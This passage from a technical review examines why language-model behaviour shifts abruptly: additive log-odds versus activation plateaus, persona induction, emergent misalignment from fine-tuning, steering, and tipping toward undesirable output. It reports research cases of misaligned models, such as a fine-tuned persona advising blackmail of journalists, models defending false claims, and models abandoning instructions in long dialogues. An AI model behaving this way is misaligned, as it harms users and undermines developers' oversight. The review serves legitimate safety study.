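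Other explanations fit the same two numbers. Longer training may make a model less sensitive to its prompt, so that each counter-example actually has less effect. It may also damage alignment in ways unrelated to the persona, which evidence against being Hitler would not repair. Measuring the log-odds at several epochs and many prompt lengths would help separate these possibilities. The curves would be parallel under the additive proposal, but would be flatter after more training if the model had become less sensitive to its prompt. Berczi and colleagues list a joint fit of this kind as future work.

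Some of the researchers' results don't fit the simple sum. After one or two epochs, the first 4 to 8 counter-examples raised the probability of the persona before further ones lowered it. They suggest that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and so triggered the persona before the content of the answers took effect. This is plausible, but it means one example can contain evidence both for and against the persona.

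They also fine-tuned a model to adopt the persona only when tags were present. Tagged counter-evidence lowered its identity score from 60 per cent to zero, while untagged counter-evidence raised it to 72 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model keeps separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text. If the beliefs were fully separate, untagged counter-evidence would have left the score at 60, but the 12-point rise could be chance if each figure comes from 100 responses.

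Three datasets from the original work on weird generalisation (German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names) produced essentially no shift with up to 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues reason that such facts don't point to a coherent persona. But fine-tuning on old bird names did make a model answer in a nineteenth-century manner, so those names can evoke some broad concept. The additive account can still hold if each bird name adds very little and several passes of training add much more. It then needs a separate conversion rate between training and prompting for each dataset, which can only be found by measuring it.

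### The same name with different behaviour

If one quantity governs a persona, all ways of raising that quantity should have the same effects. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues compared several ways of making GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The model gave nearly the same answer each time when asked who it was. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused if the persona came from examples in the prompt, and recommended finding compromising material on the journalists if the persona came from fine-tuning.

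This is hard to fit on a single scale, but it doesn't rule one out. All the identity scores were close to their maximum, where the sigmoid is flat, so log-odds of 4 and 8 would give almost the same score. The fine-tuned model could be further along the same scale. The comparison does show that identity questions stop being a useful measure once the persona is established, which is when differences in harmful behaviour start to matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed with examples in its prompt, which suggests that training the assistant character can also make a model much harder to shift.

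Sturgeon and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations, and scored statements from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones). Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the score by only 0.05 for false claims that the historical figure would have believed. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment raised it by 0.28 for false claims about historical evil. When challenged, the in-character models defended their false claims 14 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the misaligned models. Two kinds of fine-tuning can therefore both produce fluent characters while changing quite different things inside the model.

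In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for a common quantity. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in other subjects, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They varied settings such as the learning rate, training length and amount of data. They converted the rates with the probit function, which stretches both ends of the probability scale much as log-odds do. For each pair of subjects, the results from all the models and settings lay close to one straight line, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for the 14 pairs in their main comparison.

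The additive proposal predicts a straight line if fine-tuning moves one underlying quantity and the log-odds in each subject change in proportion to it. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. The line also changed when the researchers trained only three neighbouring layers. Training the last three usually gave a shallower slope for unsafe behaviour than training the first three, so once the model had learned the behaviour well, the same rate of unsafe medical advice came with less unsafe advice on other subjects. A single number for the amount of fine-tuning would not capture this difference.

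### How abruptly behaviour changes during fine-tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of two runs with different random seeds. At eight checkpoints over 40 training steps, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the gap in alignment stayed near zero until step 8, by which point the model had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task, and then grew sharply.

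The timing varied between runs. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last checkpoint without a statistically significant gap ranged from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who located the change in one run could not safely assume that it would occur at the same step in the next.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the late onset to training that continues after the model has learned its task. Steady additions to the log-odds would produce the same order of events. Suppose the log-odds of writing insecure code start at −2, those of giving a harmful answer on another subject start at −8, and each training step adds 0.4 to both. The first behaviour reaches the tipping point of zero, a 50 per cent chance, at step 5 and the second at step 20, with no change in the process. Many misaligned models never reach that point.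 The three that Sturgeon and colleagues examined gave misaligned answers only 6 to 13 per cent of the time, so on average they remained well short of it.

A signal in the training process would let developers watch for such changes without questioning the model at every step. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the weights at a given step, is the obvious candidate. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models through a very small adapter, a set of added weights that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that the adapter learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps.

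Arnold and Lörch (2025) used order parameters to separate the changes in behaviour during such training. They found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked, so the peak could at best serve as an early warning. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in the same study, alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A large gradient signal may therefore mostly reflect a model learning to write differently.

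Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce a reliable warning signal. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The gradient norm spiked once, at about step 200, and the adapter's direction turned suddenly at the same point, but misalignment did not change then. The sudden turn did not recur in later phases of training. Since they tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint and used one base model, they could have missed a brief match between these signals and misalignment, but a reliable warning sign should have passed this test.

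The most abrupt behavioural change the researchers saw was largely due to a difference in answer length. Misalignment dropped after only 40 examples of safe advice and did not return when the researchers resumed training on risky advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

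## Plateaus inside the network as a rival explanation

In the additive account, every small push moves the log-odds, and a change in behaviour looks sudden only because the sigmoid flattens both ends of the curve. A rival explanation is that the network's layers cancel small changes to an activation, so the output hardly moves until the activation reaches a boundary, and then it moves a long way at once. The range over which the output hardly moves is called a plateau.

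If the log-odds rise steadily, someone testing the model can measure the slope with a few weak pushes and estimate roughly how far away the tipping point is. If the model sits on a plateau, though, weak pushes reveal almost nothing about the distance to the edge.

### Flat ends and a jump between them

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel saw the effect in the smallest GPT-2 model. They took an activation from an early layer and rotated it towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn at random from a distribution with the same average and spread as real ones, the probabilities began to change immediately.

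Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gave the fuller description and called the flat areas stable regions. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, and recorded the activation at that word after the first layer, $A$ for one prompt and $B$ for the other. They then ran the first prompt again with that activation replaced by

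$$A+t\,(B-A)$$

for 50 evenly spaced values of $t$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved.

One pair of prompts described a house at the end of a street and ended in "was very" or "was in", which need quite different next words. As $t$ increased, the output stayed near its starting point, changed abruptly near the middle and then stayed near its end point. For a pair that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the dissimilar prompts lie in separate regions and the similar ones in the same region. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models distinguish more finely between similar prompts.

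They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. Untrained networks gave nearly straight curves. The jump became steeper with more training and in larger models. Sharpening with size is also one mark of a phase transition. Maps of the output over flat slices of activation space showed that distinct regions formed during training and the borders between them narrowed.

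In the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign between one prompt and the other, while the output appeared to cross a single boundary. The boundaries are therefore not simply places where one unit of the network switches on. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they did not explain why Gemma differed.

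### Why a network might correct errors

The usual theoretical explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is any single thing the network represents, such as a language or a tense. A space can only have as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap slightly, and each active feature produces a faint false reading on the others.

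Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 0.016, so 100 fully active features together give an inactive one a false reading of about 0.016 × √100, or 0.16. If every layer computed with such readings, the noise would compound. Each layer can remove most of the noise and keep the signal by responding very little to small readings and fully to large ones.

This would produce plateaus because a random push spreads over thousands of features and leaves each below its threshold, so later layers remove it. A push along one feature's direction is concentrated on that feature and crosses the threshold at a smaller size. Heimersheim and Mendel did find that pushes towards other real activations had an effect at smaller sizes than random ones. Heimersheim later lost some confidence in that result, because differences between the baselines may explain much of it.

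Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the plateaus. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, they interpolated between two activations as before and measured the result at various later layers. Each layer flattened the ends of the curve a little more and steepened the middle. The number of layers between the intervention and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a stronger effect than late ones.

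They then froze one type of component at a time, replacing its output with its average over the interpolation. Freezing the feed-forward parts removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention changed the curves little. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model without the usual normalisation step. Plateaus can form without a sharp threshold in any single layer, because small stretches compound. If each layer stretches the middle of the path by only 10 per cent, twenty layers stretch it about 7-fold and thirty about 17-fold.

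### Concept directions and their mixtures

A plateau alone doesn't establish error correction, since a network could be robust to small changes for other reasons. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the more specific prediction that the network should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equal push split between two.

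They built 33 concept directions from differences of means, covering contrasts such as wealth, gender, natural languages and programming languages. At layer 2 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they rotated activations towards one direction, another, or a mixture of the two, without changing their length. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves the activation near the end of the network by half the largest movement that both directions could each produce alone.

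For each mixture, let $x$ and $y$ be the push along the two directions at the breaking point, each divided by the push that direction needs by itself. The researchers fitted the boundary with a superellipse, a curve that ranges from a circle to a square:

$$x^p+y^p=1.$$

At $p=2$ the curve is a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled push as a pure direction. As $p$ grows, the curve bulges towards a square, where each direction has an independent threshold. An even mixture needs $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times the rescaled push of a pure direction. This factor is 1.05 for $p=2.3$, 1.12 for $p=3$ and 1.41 for a square.

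Across 318 pairs of concept directions, the median $p$ was 2.30 and the mean was 2.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.29 to 2.62. For random directions, the mean was 2.03. It was 2.05 for the most demanding control, differences between randomly paired activations, which have the same statistical structure as the concept directions but no shared meaning. When the researchers gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily to about 2. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in Qwen 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5 models.

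The effect is consistent but small. With $p$ at 2.3, a mixture needs only 5 per cent more push than a pure direction, far less than it would need if the thresholds were independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's real features, which would lower $p$. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave a $p$ of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so this result shows that their explanation is possible but doesn't show that large models have a $p$ of 3.

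Any excess over 2, however small, matters for the theory. Superposition requires the response to single out more directions than the activation has dimensions, which is impossible at $p=2$, where the response depends on the squares and products of the push's components. A value above 2 removes this obstacle but doesn't identify features, because in preliminary searches the researchers also found directions with a high $p$ that did not otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledge that the plateaus could come from a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface where real ones lie, without any list of features.

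### The straight-line test

Both accounts predict an S-shaped curve when we plot probability against steering strength. If we plot log-odds instead, the additive account predicts a straight line, while the plateau account predicts a flat stretch, a steep rise and another flat stretch. In the invented example below, both models start at log-odds of −6 and tip at a strength of 2.

| Strength m | Log-odds, additive | Log-odds, plateau | Probability, additive | Probability, plateau |
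|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | −3.0 | −5.9 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −5.1 | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 0.82 | 0.994 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

An additive curve whose log-odds start at −12 and rise by 6 per unit of strength stays within about 0.04 of the plateau column's probability at every strength in the table, so the probability curves alone would not show which explanation is right. The evidence is in the very small probabilities, which an experimenter can read from the model's scores but can hardly estimate by sampling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues collected 384 labelled replies per strength, and a behaviour with a probability of 0.003 would turn up about once in that many. A sampled curve can therefore look flat while the log-odds are rising.

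The choice of measurement can also create a false plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel's 40-degree result used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small pushes, it grows with the square of the push, so it starts out flat even if every log-odds rises in a straight line. Their comparison with artificial activations shows that this isn't the whole explanation, but low divergence for small pushes is poor evidence against the additive account. Log-odds and distances between activations don't have this problem.

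The clearest evidence against a straight-line change in log-odds comes from Janiak and colleagues. For their three pairs of dissimilar prompts, they also plotted the difference between the scores of the two prompts' most probable next words. This difference is the log-odds between the two words, which is the right quantity for the test. It too stayed flat, jumped, then stayed flat again. This result comes from one model with half a billion parameters, whose activations were changed after the first layer, along a path between two real activations rather than along a steering vector.

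The clearest evidence against a plateau centred on the unsteered activation comes from Xu and colleagues, who steered near the middle of the network, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 14 of Qwen 2.5 7B. Such a plateau should have kept preference log-odds flat near zero steering strength, but they rose in a roughly straight line from there before bending. The later levelling off doesn't help choose between the accounts, since both allow for it.

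Bigelow and colleagues also found a roughly linear effect at small strengths, but they fitted probabilities averaged over 100 prompts. The log-odds of such an average can look linear even if individual prompts flip abruptly. If the strengths at which the prompts flip follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, the log-odds of the average form an exactly straight line. This is less of a problem for the preference data because Xu and colleagues calculate log-odds for each request. If those log-odds are then averaged, abrupt flips would give a straight line through zero only if they were spread evenly on both sides of zero.

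If a persona's feature had to cross a threshold, steering should have little effect on an empty prompt and much more once examples had brought the feature close to that threshold. In the belief experiment, however, one value of $a$ worked for every prompt length, which counts against a strong interaction of this kind, at least on average.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that its fitted curves are inconsistent with a proportional, linear response to steering strength. However, this would be true of a curve that starts straight and bends at a ceiling as well as of one with a plateau.

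### Different layers and different readouts

The accounts mostly describe different interventions and measurements, so they mostly don't conflict. Janiak and colleagues altered activations after the first layer, so nearly the whole network could still sharpen the boundary. When they intervened after layer 7 of a 28-layer Qwen2 model, the curves were smoother, though they still jumped near the middle. Bigelow and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at layer 12 of 32. Since the plateaus in GPT-2 depend on depth, we would expect a weaker plateau at that layer, and none for steering at the very end of the network.

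Both effects are possible because the final scores depend on the steering vector plus whatever the later layers add in response. If those layers add little, the log-odds rise almost linearly. The output stays flat only if they add something that nearly cancels the vector, and how much they cancel can vary with the layer and the direction.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs of such subtraction in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Real activations generally grow longer from layer to layer. Artificial ones with matching statistics often shrank, which can happen only if a layer's contribution points against the activation it receives. After further layers, the artificial activations grew at closer to the rate of real ones. At the best layer of each model, ranking by growth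 alone placed a real activation above an artificial one at least 96 per cent of the time.

But depth can't be the whole explanation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their test at layers 5, 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and $p$ stayed above 2. Layer 20 is where Xu and colleagues found their straight line in the chat version of the same model. If the whole late activation responded linearly to a push, its distance from the starting point would give a $p$ of 2, so the response at layer 20 isn't fully linear.

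The two measurements are still compatible. The superellipse describes the movement of thousands of numbers at half its maximum, while preference is a single log-odds measured from zero upwards. A network can suppress most of a vector's effect and still pass on the difference that decides between two answers. This may be more likely with steering vectors, because experimenters choose them for their effect on behaviour. The Gemma results also suggest that method matters. Gemma was the exception for Janiak and colleagues but the main model for Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who rotated activations instead of mixing them in a straight line.

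Finlayson and colleagues also found boundaries in the middle of the network. They traced circles through activation space and measured how much layers 16 to 19 of a Llama model stretched each part. English, Chinese and Greek activations each lay in their own area of low stretching, or basin, with a ridge of high stretching between them. As the activation moved from the English basin to the Chinese one, the most probable next token changed from English to Chinese. The additive account also predicts a switch in the most probable token, so the switch doesn't favour either explanation.

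The steering test by Finlayson and colleagues is more informative. They set the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On web text, this made the most probable next token Chinese 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed strength. Under the additive account, a separate strength for each prompt should also help, because prompts start at different log-odds, but that account doesn't explain why the basin's lowest point, where stretching is least, should be a good place to stop. The gain of three percentage points suggests that the basins affect behaviour, but a fixed strength already achieved most of the effect.

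They also steered the activation at only the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens fell in the same basin without any more steering.

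## Shifts partway through a response or conversation

In the refusal experiment, steering one token changed the rest of the reply. Unsteered tokens can also affect what follows, because a model computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written. A response can therefore change character halfway through without anyone intervening.

Researchers have two main explanations for these shifts. One is that the model's own output gradually outweighs the prompt, so that undesirable content overtakes desirable content at a step one could calculate in advance. The other is that the ending of a response depends on a few tokens, and chance determines which of them the model writes.

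### Competition for attention

The formula for that step comes from *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), by two physicists at George Washington University. They treated a response as a string of items, each a word, a phrase or a sentence, and sorted them by content. $A$ stands for neutral content such as a question, $B$ for desirable content and $D$ for undesirable content. (That paper used G for good and B for bad, but the later papers use the letters given here.) Each type of content has a fixed vector. The dot product of two vectors is large when both are long and point in similar directions.

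Their model of text generation is a single attention head, one of the many units that make up the attention part of each layer. It repeats four steps:

1. Take the dot product of the last item in the text with every item so far, including itself.
2. Exponentiate the results and divide by their total, which gives attention weights that add up to one.
3. Multiply each item's vector by its weight and add them up to get the context vector.
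4. Score each candidate for the next item by its dot product with the context vector, and append the one with the highest score.

Suppose the prompt at first favours $B$, the desirable content. Each new $B$ takes some attention away from the prompt and turns the context vector towards $B$. The model would then favour $B$ indefinitely, unless $D$, the undesirable content, has a larger dot product with $B$ than $B$ has with itself. In that case, each new $B$ moves the balance a little towards $D$.

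After $n$ items of type $B$, each prompt item $P_i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{P_i\cdot B}$ and each $B$ has a weight proportional to $e^{B\cdot B}$. The scores of $B$ and $D$ are equal when the prompt's support for $B$ matches the support that the $n$ copies of $B$ give to $D$:

$$\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot B}\,(P_i\cdot B-P_i\cdot D)=n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,(B\cdot D-B\cdot B).$$

Solving for $n$ gives the tipping point,

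$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B-P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B}}{(B\cdot D-B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B}},$$

rounded up to a whole number. It counts the desirable items the model generates before the first undesirable one, unlike $N^*$, which counts examples that someone has put in the prompt.

Johnson and Huo (2025) used these vectors in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*: $A=(0.383,-0.321)$, $B=(0.820,0)$ and $D=(0.866,0.500)$. For a prompt consisting of a single $A$, the formula gives 0.196 ÷ 0.074, or about 2.6, which rounds up to 3.

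| Text so far | Attention on the prompt | Score of B | Score of D | Next item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.314 | 0.171 | B |
| AB | 0.41 | 0.525 | 0.488 | B |
| ABB | 0.26 | 0.580 | 0.571 | B |
| ABBB | 0.19 | 0.605 | 0.608 | D |

$D$ overtakes by only 0.004, but its lead grows to 0.085 at the next step because $D$ is now in the text and has a large dot product with itself. The output then stays undesirable.

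Small changes to the prompt can move the tipping point. Adding an item with the vector (0.2, 0.2), which is better aligned with $D$ than with $B$, lowers $n^*$ from 3 to 1. Adding an item with the vector (−0.2, −0.2) raises it to 4, and repeating the neutral question raises it to 6. An item at right angles to both $B$ and $D$ has no effect. Johnson and Huo therefore predict that saying "please" and "thank you" makes almost no difference, since polite words have little to do with the subject of the answer. A prompt can also push $n^*$ beyond the length of the response, which prevents tipping in practice. Only changing the vectors, for instance through training, can remove the tipping point altogether.

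### Tests on language models

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) compared the formula with the output of six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. These are small, older models, with 124 to 410 million parameters and without the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The prompts were three leading questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", and a control question about the capital of France. For each question, the researchers built $B$ and $D$ by averaging late-layer activations over six desirable phrases and six undesirable ones. Each model then wrote 300 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.

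Excluding the control, the researchers scored whether the formula correctly predicted immediate ($n^*=0$) or delayed tipping in 18 combinations of model and prompt. It was right in 15 of the 16 cases that were not close to the boundary. Across all 18, they credit it with 16 correct predictions, compared with 13 for a rule that always predicts immediate tipping. A difference of three cases is weak evidence. Even if the cases were independent, a method with the simple rule's 72 per cent accuracy would get at least 16 right about 9 per cent of the time by luck. The cases aren't independent, because every model was given the same three questions.

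The test is also partly circular. The researchers let the model write one token and predicted immediate tipping if the resulting activation had a larger dot product with $D$ than with $B$. Their token-level measure of what the model did starts with the same check on the same activation, so predictions of immediate tipping agree with the observation by construction. The formula matters only when tipping is delayed. Always predicting immediate tipping was right 13 times, so only five cases could test the formula, and a prediction could be scored as correct even if it gave the wrong number of steps.

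A separate check avoids the circularity. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, labelled 704 sentences of output as desirable or undesirable, and human labels agreed with it completely. In 16 of the 18 cases, the labels and the vector-based measure agreed on whether undesirable content appeared. Both exceptions involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" has a vector close to that of "The Earth is flat" but means the opposite. However, Claude also labelled off-topic and degenerate sentences as undesirable. Small models that always choose the most probable token easily fall into repetition, so many of the matches may have little to do with harmful content.

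Johnson and Huo (May 2026) extended the test in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* to a seventh model, a 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia. The formula predicted the timing correctly in 19 of 21 cases (90 per cent), or 18 of 19 when two cases near the boundary are excluded. They compare this with a 50 per cent baseline, which is easier to beat than the simple rule's 72 per cent in the earlier test. The prediction method is the same, so it is still circular. The evidence for larger models comes from only one model and three questions.

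The preference for $D$ over $B$ changed through the layers of the 12-billion-parameter model. For the flat-Earth question, it was slightly negative in the early layers, which favours the desirable answer, but by the last layer it was positive and 405 times its early size. For the question about France, it grew only 25-fold. Activations generally get longer with depth, so any dot product should grow somewhat, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the questions. The preference therefore seems to form inside the network and not in the vectors of the input words.

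### One head, fixed vectors and greedy decoding

A real model has many heads in each layer, learned matrices that transform the vectors before any dot product, and information about word order. The formula replaces all of this with one effective head. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) allows one effective head per layer, but still leaves out the learned matrices and word order. In the May paper, Johnson and Huo ran similar vectors through a complete transformer block with ten heads, normalisation and a feed-forward part, using 50 sets of random weights. Tipping came at step 5.1 on average, compared with step 4 for the simple head. But they made the attention matrices by adding a little noise to those of the simple head, and training can produce very different matrices, so the test shows only that small disturbances have a small effect.

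The condition for delayed tipping, $B\cdot D>B\cdot B$, can hold only if $D$ is longer than $B$, because a vector no longer than $B$ cannot have a larger dot product with $B$ than $B$ has with itself. But real models rescale their activations before computing attention, which removes most differences in length unless the learned matrices restore them. Johnson and Huo apply the formula to activations that have not been rescaled.

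The result can also be very sensitive to the vectors, because the formula divides by a difference that may be small. In the worked case, $B\cdot D$ exceeds $B\cdot B$ by 0.038. Lowering the first component of $D$ from 0.866 to 0.825 raises $n^*$ from 3 to 28, and at 0.82 tipping never happens. Averages over six phrases are unlikely to be that precise. When the researchers resampled their phrases for the February paper, the plausible range for the question's preference between $B$ and $D$ often included zero, so even the sign of the preference was uncertain.

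The jump in the worked case comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the option with the highest score. $B$'s lead shrinks gradually, from 0.143 to 0.037 to 0.009, before $D$ overtakes it. If the model chose between $B$ and $D$ by applying softmax to their scores, the probability of $D$ would rise only from 0.46 to 0.50 over those steps, though longer vectors would produce a bigger change. Chatbots normally sample their output, so undesirable content could appear before or after $n^*$.

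### Tokens that decide the answer

Sampling can itself cause a sudden shift. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, single tokens that greatly change a response's likely outcome. At each position in one GPT-3.5 response, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, let the model finish the response 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers. This gave them a distribution of final answers at each position, and they used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in it.

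In one example, the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most probable final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", the start of the wrong name, and nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. The model's estimated confidence would have been about 40 per cent at the first token and almost 100 per cent at the last. Other shifts were harder to foresee. In a word problem, the most probable answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

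The researchers analysed about 30 responses for each of seven tasks. The share of responses with at least one sudden change ranged from zero for coin-flip puzzles to 63 per cent for puzzles about the last letters of names. It was 43 per cent for a general-knowledge test. Analysing a single response took about a million tokens, which limited the number of samples at each position. *Forking Fast* (2026) found that small samples can produce apparent jumps by chance. With many more samples, the distribution became smooth at almost every position, but the sudden changes at key forking points remained.

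A fork is less predictable than Johnson and Huo's tipping point. Before the model samples a token, the distribution of final answers is the average of the distributions that would follow each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Even if this distribution is about to jump, we can't use it to predict the direction. For the tipping point, the attention formula determines $n^*$ as soon as the prompt is complete.

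*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) explains such changes by the way generation narrows a broad set of possible outputs to a smaller one. In one of its examples, a model is in either a strong mode, where each step is correct with probability $0.5+\Delta$, or a weak mode, where the probability is $0.5-\Delta$. The mode becomes clear from the text within a "critical window" whose width is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, however long the response is. This fits the log-odds account. Each step in the strong mode adds an average of $2\Delta\ln\frac{0.5+\Delta}{0.5-\Delta}$ to the log-odds of that mode, which is 0.08 for $\Delta=0.1$ and 0.83 for $\Delta=0.3$. Going from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore take about 54 steps for $\Delta=0.1$ and 5 for $\Delta=0.3$, whereas at a forking token a single step supplies most of the evidence.

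They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by cutting responses off at successive points and completing them 100 times from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 0.5 between neighbouring points. On a set of mathematics problems, this happened in 42 per cent of responses from Llama 3.1, 30 per cent from Phi-3 and 17 per cent from Qwen 2.5. Responses with critical windows were less accurate, by 3 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and test. Hard questions would produce both more jumps and more mistakes, because a model that reliably knows an answer will reach it from any cut-off point, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the jumps cause errors.

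Forks often occur around important steps in the reasoning, even when the tokens look trivial. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used the model's confidence to select forking points. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, 83 per cent of these points fell within or just after a key step, and common forking tokens included equals signs and single digits.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether steering still works after a token that changes a model's probable final answer. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about a book sold at a 3 per cent profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and its probable final answer changed from a profit to a loss. Steering towards the correct answer had worked fairly well before that token, but its success then fell almost to zero. Across positions in the text, steering success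 correlated with the unsteered probability of the correct answer at 0.57 on logarithmic scales.

Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. The additive account predicts the same pattern even if the vector's effect on the log-odds never changes. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but raises 0.002 only to about 0.015. Zur and colleagues measured success as the increase in probability, using ten continuations at each position, so such a small increase would usually look like a failure. They also ran the steering analysis on only four questions.

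In a separate test with ten questions, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the distribution of final answers from activations partway through a response. Llama's own activations gave better predictions than those of a Gemma model processing the same text, with an error of 0.11 compared with 0.19. So Llama's activations seem to contain information about its eventual answer that is harder to recover from the text alone.

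### Long conversations

In a conversation, the model continues a text that includes its own earlier replies and the user's messages. The May paper by Johnson and Huo includes an analysis of 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Undesirable replies were more likely when a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7, where 1 means no effect) and when the user's latest message was undesirable (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference (1.04).

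Johnson and Huo argue that only their theory predicts this pattern, but the additive account predicts something similar, because undesirable turns act as examples of undesirable behaviour, while length alone is not evidence either way. The analysis used message labels and no activations, so it can't show which mechanism was at work.

*From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory study by a student, looked for the moment at which a model stops following an instruction. It tested Llama 3.1 70B in 26 dialogues of 50 turns each. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 of them, and 20 of those failures were abrupt, most often around turn 10. In 14 of the dialogues, the instruction was never to use contractions such as "don't". The model broke that instruction in nine of the 14, abruptly in at least eight cases. It failed in all 12 of the other dialogues, which had different instructions.

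The study recorded activations only at every fifth turn up to turn 30, so a change that took three or four turns would look like a jump. Because a contraction is either present or absent, the first would also appear suddenly even if the chance of using one rose slowly, and it would then serve as an example for later replies. A rise in variance is one of the usual warning signs of a transition, but the activations showed none before a failure. Two of the model's 80 layers predicted with 85.7 per cent accuracy (12 out of 14) whether a dialogue would fail, but always predicting failure would be right for 9 of the 14 contraction dialogues. With so few dialogues and so many layers to choose from, the difference could easily be chance. The study tested one model and made no interventions that could show what caused the failures.

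Long conversations don't always end in abrupt failure. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from the intended behaviour settled at a stable level, and that simple reminders reduced them.

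## How sharp the shifts are, and whether they are phase transitions

Studies of these shifts call them sudden, abrupt or sharp, usually without saying how wide they are. One simple measure of width is how far the control parameter has to move for the probability of a behaviour to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. On a sigmoid, this always takes the same change in log-odds, because the log-odds are −ln 9 at 10 per cent and ln 9 at 90 per cent:

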